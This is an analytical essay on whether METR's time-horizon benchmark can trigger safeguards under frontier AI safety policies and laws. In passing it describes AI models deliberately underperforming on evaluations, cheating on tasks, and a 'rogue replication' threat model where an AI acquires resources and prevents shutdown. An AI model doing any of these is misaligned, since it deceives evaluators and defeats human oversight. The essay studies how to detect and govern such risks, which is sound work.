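Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, required stronger safeguards once a model gained certain dangerous abilities, including the ability to do AI research. A model would cross the AI research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically sped up the growth of AI capabilities. As an earlier and easier test, the company asked whether a model could "autonomously perform a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks".

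Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't do the checkpoint tasks couldn't replace a researcher, but that a model that could do them might still fall well short of one. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would therefore test for the full threshold and specify the safeguards in more detail. By that point it also aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. If the company couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

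Anthropic wrote this five months before METR published its first time horizons, and the wording doesn't specify a success rate, whose hours count or which tasks make up a "wide range". The choice of success rate alone could have changed the date a model met the threshold by months. By METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 was well past two hours at 50% success in November 2025, but Opus 4.6 hadn't reached two hours at 80% in February 2026.

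In practice, Anthropic set pass marks on particular tests. Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, lists a data-deduplication task from METR and a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its autonomy tests. The online primer *Claude 4* gives the results for Claude Opus 4:

| Test | Result | Level for ruling out the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication: share of attempts with an F1 score of at least 80% | 32.6% | 20% |
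| Hard SWE-bench problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 on average (40%) | 50% |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged duplicates that are real with the share of real duplicates that the model finds. Opus 4 was above the limit on one test and below it on the other. METR's 50% horizon for the model, 86 minutes on the original suite, would also have put it below the checkpoint. The disagreement had little practical effect, because Anthropic released Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standards anyway after it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

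Anthropic overhauled the policy in February 2026, and the checkpoint is not among the thresholds in the version that took effect on July 8 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). In that version, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its existing tests were also becoming less useful. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate". Anthropic does suggest in the July policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, and a new task-time checkpoint could be one of them.

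### METR's assessments of OpenAI's models

METR has made the fullest use of the time horizon as evidence about danger. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its GPT-5 report, dated August 7, 2025, as a partnership with the developer. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create either of two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise sets off a rapid explosion in capabilities, and "rogue replication", in which an AI obtains the resources it needs to run independently of people and keeps them from shutting it down.

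METR repeated the assessment that November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It wanted to cover models that OpenAI might build over the next six months, because both dangers could arise before a public release. METR estimated the growth rate of OpenAI models' horizons and projected it forward from the new model's horizon. To be cautious, it assumed that OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release, and it took the 97.5th percentile of the resampled projections. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other projection methods would also give an upper limit below 20 hours.

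METR then argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fall short of both dangers. Even with an AI that writes code instantly, researchers can't get a tenfold speed-up if reviewing and correcting the code takes more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so agents would fail more than one in five day-long tasks and people would have to check their work.

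Rogue replication would require even more reliability, since the AI would have to evade police and fraud investigators. Real settings are also messier than benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

METR therefore considered twenty hours too low for these dangers, but did not say in the report how many hours would be enough. Besides the horizon, the argument relied on METR's examination of the model's written reasoning and on assurances from OpenAI, for example that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. METR did not verify these assurances, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. For GPT-5, METR said that OpenAI's answers to a similar "assurance checklist" had increased its confidence that the results weren't misleading.

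The method's uncertainties mattered less here because the measured horizon was far below 20 hours. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, but neither changed METR's conclusion.

It was less clear whether the suite could have detected a 20-hour horizon. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. It was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR called these figures a lower bound on the longest horizon its suite could measure, but warned that picking the luckiest results had inflated them.

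METR's projection held for OpenAI's next models. In April 2026, GPT-5.4's reported horizon was within the projected worst case, even with cheating counted as success. But by November, METR was reporting horizons of around a working week for recent models, about twice the 20-hour level. METR therefore can't use the same argument to show that these models are safe, though the longer horizons don't prove that they are dangerous.

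Companies also cite the horizon as supporting evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions METR's 16-hour figure along with the company's own data, including an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer. Anthropic says that increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The July 2026 policy defines its threshold for automated AI research by AI's effect on the pace of progress. A model also crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

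The acceleration route requires capabilities to advance at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect. This rate must also be twice the fastest that the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration if it continues.

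Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain over the same period would be 81-fold. Doubling the rate is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress.

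The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold. The company's planned safeguards include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. Many of these plans are part of a safety roadmap, and the company says the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments".

Some duties are firmer. If Anthropic issues a heavily redacted risk report on a model above the threshold, it must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. That promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

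### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated the pace of progress at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free access to its models.

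For the published part of its evidence, METR relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

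Like the time horizon, the index depends on analytical choices. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The threshold is 2, so the same scores could put Anthropic well below or well above it.

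METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, though it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the rate's increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. That could still satisfy the policy, because it only requires automation to plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

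METR based its overall judgement of about twofold acceleration partly on redacted evidence. It wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is disputed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

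In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its stock-market filing that autumn, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra, who didn't take part in METR's assessment, thinks METR's findings show that the company has already met it.

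In a May review, METR (2026) also said that Anthropic's previous assessment, a February report, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

### Other frameworks and laws

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also defines dangerous AI research ability by its effects. A model reaches the "High" level if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. This threshold is set in calendar time, not in the time people take to complete a task.

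Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress compared with historical rates. Another covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

Governments have mostly set numerical thresholds for computing power and company size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for companies to define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do, but it doesn't set a threshold in hours of human task time.

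California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

A time horizon could still become binding under these laws. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and allows fines if they don't. A developer that wrote a forty-hour limit into its framework would therefore be legally required to follow it, even though the legislature didn't choose that number.

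### Missing and late measurements

A rule based on METR's published horizons would also need to deal with models that don't have one. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize tests that inform assessments of dangerous autonomy, though it sometimes tests a model for research or out of curiosity.

The roughly one thousand runs in an evaluation should take about a day, but set-up, equipment failures, task repairs and checks for cheating typically extend the whole process to at least one to two weeks. METR publishes the result only when the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate.

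METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart about two weeks after Anthropic released it in February 2026, but took eleven weeks to add Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. If the best models' horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% in eleven weeks.

The delay from waiting for a public release matters more when the danger is automated AI research, because a company can use a model for that work before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR obtained benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to them. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, so it could not run its time-horizon tests on them. METR can test models before release when developers cooperate, but a rule that depended on those results would have to require developers to give METR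 access.

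## Whether a safeguard trigger can rest on the number

Even with full access and prompt results, a rule-maker would have to decide how far to trust the figure. In its original paper, METR called robust benchmarks "the foundation for responsible AI governance". Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, was more modest in METR's January note, where he wrote that the most important results were the long-run doubling time and the date when the trend reaches one working month, "not the exact time horizon of any particular model". A trigger, however, depends on a particular model's time horizon. Witkin thinks nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark and that people should look for better information elsewhere.

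A sceptic could build these doubts into an argument:

1. A trigger should give the same verdict under any reasonable way of measuring.
2. The time horizon gives different verdicts under different reasonable methods.
3. None of those methods has a better claim than the others to be the right one.
4. The time horizon therefore can't serve as a trigger on its own.

Neither Kwa nor Witkin states the argument this way, and Witkin would probably reject the horizon even as supporting evidence. But the argument covers most of what critics have said about the figure, and anyone who wants a forty-hour rule has to find a fault in it.

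### Arbitrary rules that still work

Requiring every reasonable method to agree is too strict a test for a trigger, because many workable laws would fail it. A country with a voting age of 18 could reasonably have chosen 17 or 19, and some 17-year-olds know more about politics than most adults. The law still works because everyone who checks a person's birth certificate gets the same answer about whether that person is old enough to vote.

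Fuel economy testing is a closer parallel to AI testing. In *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce describes the chassis dynamometer, a machine that simulates road resistance so that regulators can test a car indoors. Its repeatable measurements of fuel efficiency made American fuel economy standards possible. Every manufacturer faces the same test, even though it doesn't exactly match anyone's real driving.

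METR could likewise freeze its tasks, human times, scoring rules and curve. Different evaluators who followed this protocol should then get similar horizons for the same model. METR got similar horizons with two testing programs on TH1.1, but not on the older tasks.

Once models solve most of the tasks in a suite, someone has to replace them, and the new tasks can move an unchanged model across a safeguard threshold. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 18 minutes on TH1 and 3 hours 34 minutes on TH1.1. Under a three-hour trigger, OpenAI would have needed no new safeguards for GPT-5 in 2025 but would have needed them in January 2026.

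A regulator could adjust the trigger when the task suite changes, as exam boards adjust the pass mark for each new paper. In METR's January comparison, five of the retested models had horizons of about an hour or more, and their TH1.1 figures were on average 1.23 times their TH1 figures. A three-hour trigger on TH1 would therefore become 3 hours 41 minutes on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5 would then be above the trigger on both suites, and the other four models would be below it.

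GPT-5 would stay below the limit by only seven minutes, though, and the individual ratios ranged from 1.07 to 1.55, so the conversion would put some models close to the limit on the wrong side of it. The conversion also requires models that both suites can measure well. TH1.1 can't measure any model well at forty hours, so a regulator who moved a forty-hour trigger from TH1.1 to TH2 would have to use a conversion factor derived from much weaker models.

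A fixed protocol also lets developers train for the tasks it tests. *How to game the METR plot* made this complaint about a chart that had no legal force. If a high figure triggered costly safeguards, a developer would instead have a reason to keep its figure low by neglecting the skills in the suite.

The sceptic's demand is too strong. Every threshold has borderline cases, and a trigger can still work if most models fall clearly on one side or the other. The problem with the time horizon is that its borderline range is too wide.

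### A few months either way

One defence of the horizon is that errors that look large in hours correspond to short periods of progress. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a 2026 explainer, argues that it doesn't matter whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours, and that policymakers should pay more attention to the slope of the curve. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap is about six weeks of progress. Most of the measurement errors that anyone has estimated come to less than five months on that trend.

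This is a good defence of METR's forecasts but a weaker defence of a trigger, because safeguards also take months to build. Although fast growth makes an error in hours less important, it makes each month of delay more serious. Suppose a company needs six months to improve its security and starts when its best model reaches a horizon of forty hours. On the same trend, its best model will reach about 127 hours by the time the work is finished.

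The defence also covers only errors in measuring METR's own kind of task. Naam compares benchmark figures with work inside AI companies, puts the gap at 15 to 18 months, and thinks it is widening. The gap shows that a forty-hour rule about benchmark tasks and one about a company's research would take effect more than a year apart, though it doesn't prove that METR measured its tasks badly.

Witkin found a similar conflict inside METR's original data. No model at the time passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He considers those tasks more realistic and argued that this should have been the headline result. A trigger based on them would have gone off much later.

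A regulator who took the explainer's advice literally could make the growth rate the trigger. The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in human times, as ErnestScribbler found, but it still depends on the suite and the starting year. A rule that responds only when growth speeds up would never take effect if horizons kept doubling every four months, even though that is eightfold growth a year. A company can use the growth rate to decide when to start preparing, but it also needs to know which level to prepare for.

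Reasonable methods therefore give different results, as the sceptic says, at least for models near the limit. Kwa wrote in METR's January note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A trigger would make differences of that size matter whenever a model was close to the limit.

### Choosing the method to fit the threat

Which method is best depends on what the rule is for, so the claim that no method is privileged is the weakest part of the sceptic's argument. If the danger is an AI company automating its own research, the relevant tasks are that company's research tasks, and the human times should come from staff who already know the code. A rule about hacking would use security tasks and the times of people new to the system. The threat also determines which success rate matters.

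Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for a meaningful horizon supports this. They ask whether solving the tasks makes an AI capable "in the sense that we wish", and whether human time captures something the user wants to know. Neither question has an answer until someone states a purpose.

A rule-maker can use a rule's purpose to decide which hours to count, but needs an argument linking a given horizon to a given harm to decide how many of those hours are dangerous. Kwa's note describes the evidence needed for one part of such an argument, converting a horizon into a speed-up of research. Evaluators would have to watch people do tasks of various lengths using models with various horizons, and record how long each person spent writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output and writing code by hand. Kwa suggests using screen recordings or coding-tool logs. METR's task suite contains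 none of this information.

Longer horizons are even harder to interpret. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the feedback a manager would normally give, or with no help. He says there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which a model works back and forth with a person.

Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A rule-maker worried about such work couldn't use hours as the scale for a trigger.

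METR made one serious attempt to link horizons to harm when it reasoned that models with 20-hour horizons would still be too weak to cause the dangers it was assessing. A short horizon is decent evidence of safety, but a long one only removes that evidence and does not show that a model is dangerous.

### The Keeling Curve

Steinhardt makes the best-known case for using METR's chart to guide policy. He compares the measurements that AI needs with the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that became a foundation of modern climate policy. He finds METR's time horizons a compelling example of such a measurement, because agents that can complete week-long tasks unsupervised pose very different problems from agents limited to a few minutes of work.

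The chart already has some of that influence. Nguyen and Fithian say it helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They also point out that the Keeling Curve records a physical quantity, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on a model of the data and can be improved with a better one.

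Another difference, which Steinhardt himself points out, is that the right quantity to measure is "less obvious" for AI. Carbon dioxide was an obvious choice because scientists understood how emissions lead to warming.

Steinhardt's essay gives less support to a horizon trigger than the comparison with the Keeling Curve suggests. He separates measurements that orient strategy from measurements that make rules enforceable, and he puts both the Keeling Curve and METR's horizons in the first group. His examples of the second group are the dynamometer and the continuous monitoring of industrial emissions, which cap-and-trade schemes needed to charge each polluter. Regulators do not fine individual factories based on the carbon dioxide level over Hawaii, which the Keeling Curve records. He says enforceable rules for AI need reproducible evaluation suites, since developers currently decide how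 to measure their own systems.

### A forty-hour trigger and Claude Opus 4.6

Suppose a company had promised at the start of 2026 to introduce stronger safeguards once a model's 50% horizon passed forty hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate is less than a third of the limit, but the interval extends well above it.

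The company could ask how likely it is that the true horizon exceeds forty hours. METR publishes no such probability. A rough one follows from assuming that the horizon has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and matching that curve to the interval:

1. The natural logarithms of 5.3 and 66 are 1.67 and 4.19. The point halfway between them is 2.93, which corresponds to 18.7 hours.
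2. The middle 95% of a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is (4.19 − 1.67)/3.92, or 0.64.
3. The logarithm of 40 is 3.69, which is 1.18 standard deviations above the midpoint.
4. About 12% of a bell curve lies above that point.

Whether 12% is enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and missing a real crossing does 10, and call the probability of a crossing p. The expected harm is then 10p from waiting and 1 − p from acting. Acting does less expected harm when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 12%, the expected harm is 1.2 units from waiting and 0.88 from acting, so the company should introduce the safeguards.

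A slightly different curve reverses this decision. The lognormal curve has its midpoint at 18.7 hours instead of METR's estimate of 12 because the interval is lopsided. If the midpoint stays at 12 hours and the curve spreads further upwards than downwards, the chance of being above forty hours is about 8%, and the company should wait. With the lognormal curve, the company should act if a missed crossing is more than about 7.4 times as bad as a false alarm. With the second curve, that threshold rises to about 11 times. Probably nobody could estimate the ratio well enough to choose between those numbers.

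METR's interval describes how much the estimate would vary on similar suites, so neither percentage is strictly a probability that the true horizon is above forty hours. To get that probability, the company would also have to say what it thought likely before the test. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra noted, and even the fast trend of one doubling every 89 days would have put the new model below ten hours. Someone who trusted that trend would give a horizon above forty hours less than a 12% chance.

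The interval also leaves out errors that all the tasks share. Correcting for noise in the human times divides Opus 4.6's horizon by 1.57, and moving the lognormal curve down by that factor cuts the 12% to about 3%. Allowing for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would lift the 12% to between 21% and 28%. The same calculation gives 24% with the interval that METR first published, from 6 to nearly 98 hours, before it fixed a code error in March.

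The timing is just as uncertain. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon in February means the best models would reach 40 hours in August 2026. Starting from 5.3 hours would move that date to late December, and starting from 66 hours would move it back to November 2025, before the company made its promise.

METR's newer suite wouldn't have settled whether models had reached the limit either. Recent models reportedly reached a time horizon of one week in November 2026, but METR counts a working week as about 38.5 hours, just under the company's forty-hour limit. That limit is also two and a half times the level above which METR calls its measurements on the old suite unreliable, so the old suite couldn't reliably measure that high.

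### Five ways to write the rule

The company could have written its promise differently. Each rule in the table protects against a danger assumed to begin at forty hours.

| Rule | Verdict on Opus 4.6 | Errors it allows for | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act when the estimate reaches 40 hours | Wait | None | All |
| Act when the top of the interval reaches 40 hours | Act | Chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs | Biased human times, the gap to real work |
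| Act when the estimate comes within a set number of doublings of 40 hours | Act, with the margin calculated below | Biases of known size, time to build safeguards | Larger biases, changes in the growth rate |
| Start a full assessment at 10 hours | Assess | Most errors in hours, because a false alarm is cheap | Mistakes in the assessment |
| Combine the horizon with other evidence | Depends on the evidence | Hidden ability, the gap to real work | Errors that the different kinds of evidence share |

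A rule based on the estimate alone is the easiest to check and the hardest to dispute. But if METR's estimates are too low as often as they are too high, a rule that triggers at forty hours will miss about half of the models whose true horizon is exactly forty hours.

Using the top of the interval makes poor measurement count against the developer. On TH1, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 21 hours, and on TH1.1, which had more long tasks, it was about 12. A rule that set the trigger at an upper limit of 15 hours would have required Anthropic to act on the TH1 result but not on the TH1.1 result. This would give a developer over the threshold a useful incentive to pay for more long tasks.

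But a trigger based on the upper limit can give perverse results. METR's upper limit for Claude Mythos Preview was 55 hours, lower than the 66 hours for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview had the longer estimated horizon. A 60-hour threshold would have required safeguards for Opus 4.6 but not for Mythos Preview, the stronger model.

A safety margin deals with the time that safeguards take to build. If L is that time, D is the doubling time and b is the largest factor by which the estimate might be too low, the company should act at

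limit ÷ (b × 2^(L/D))

With a limit of forty hours, six months to build the safeguards, a doubling time of 3.6 months and a factor of 2.3 for unrepresentative baseliners, the company should act at about five and a half hours, nearly three doublings below the limit. Opus 4.6 is well past that point and Opus 4.5 fell about ten minutes short, so borderline cases still occur. If the doubling time were 89 days, the company should act at 4.2 hours, and with the original seven months, at 9.6.

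The margin's main advantage is that it moves the decision to a part of the scale where METR's suite worked reasonably well. Its drawback is that the company will often act early. If the estimate is not too low after all, the safeguards will be ready about four months before the best models reach forty hours. How much that matters depends on the safeguards. Four months of extra logging is a small burden, but a company that holds back a model for that long could lose its place in the market.

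With a checkpoint, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary assessment. If missing a crossing is a hundred times as bad as that, the company should start an assessment whenever the probability of a crossing is above 1/101, or about 1%. Every probability calculated for Opus 4.6, from 3% to 28%, is above that, so the choice of curve and the disputed corrections no longer affect the decision. The horizon seems best suited to this use, which resembles how Anthropic used its two-to-eight-hour tasks in 2024.

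However, an assessment takes time. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks. A checkpoint also works only once, and every leading model is now likely to be past ten hours. A company would therefore need either a series of higher checkpoints, each with a task suite that can measure it, or a full assessment of every major model.

It also matters who does the assessment. METR reports in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A company could commit to such a standard when it sets the checkpoint, before it knows whether it will like the result.

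### Adding other evidence

The horizon doesn't show whether a model did its best. A model that deliberately fails long tasks gets a short horizon and looks safe. To check GPT-5 for this, METR had another AI review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and it also caught many cases of cheating.

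When METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk, it also reported that the model had no risk-critical changes in architecture, training incentives or access. A change in any of these could have made the earlier evidence a poor guide to the model's risk, even if METR had measured the time horizon precisely.

A binding rule would have to specify how to combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose a company has two tests, each of which misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If a flag from either test triggers safeguards, the company misses 4% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 19% of harmless ones. If both tests must flag a model, the company wrongly flags 1% of harmless models but misses 36% of dangerous ones. For severe dangers, the first rule is better.

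Real tests share some of their errors, so the gain would be smaller. Most benchmarks, for instance, use tasks that a program can score, so a model trained heavily on such tasks will look strong on all of them. Adding five more coding benchmarks to the horizon would do little to address Naam's objection. Adding records of real work, staff interviews or tasks that people grade would help more.

Combined evidence also leaves more room for judgement, which makes it easier for a developer to justify not acting. A rule can limit this by requiring safeguards above a certain horizon unless the developer persuades an outside reviewer that the model is safe.

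### Alternatives to the horizon

Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress measures the danger more directly than the time horizon does. But the range of METR's estimate was too wide to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and Cotra and the company disagree about this.

The answer again depends partly on which line someone draws through the points. In November, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, posted several redrawings of METR's graph of Anthropic's capability scores. dprkay suspected that Anthropic's Mythos models had produced a single large jump, followed by moderate acceleration. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay thought a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. The redrawings were quick and not a full statistical analysis. Still, 1.63 is below the threshold of two, while METR's own line through the published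 scores comes very close to that threshold.

Outsiders also have less evidence to work with than they do for time horizons. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason to keep the evidence private, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the analysis in the way that ErnestScribbler, and Nguyen and Fithian, did with METR's public data. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company so close to its own threshold, and wants developers to compete to publish more data about how AI performs in their own research. Such data would help show how benchmark performance differs from performance in real work, although it would also depend on which tasks staff choose to give to AI.

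METR has also begun to test the effect on researchers directly. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

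This is much closer to the evidence that Kwa said was missing, because it measures how much human time a better model saves. It also doesn't require an estimate of how long the task would take someone without AI. But the 1.8 compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much faster a researcher works with either model than alone. It also comes from a single task with a numerical score, the kind of problem on which Opus 4.6 had already done unusually well in METR's suite. A trigger based on such experiments would need many more tasks, which someone would have to choose.
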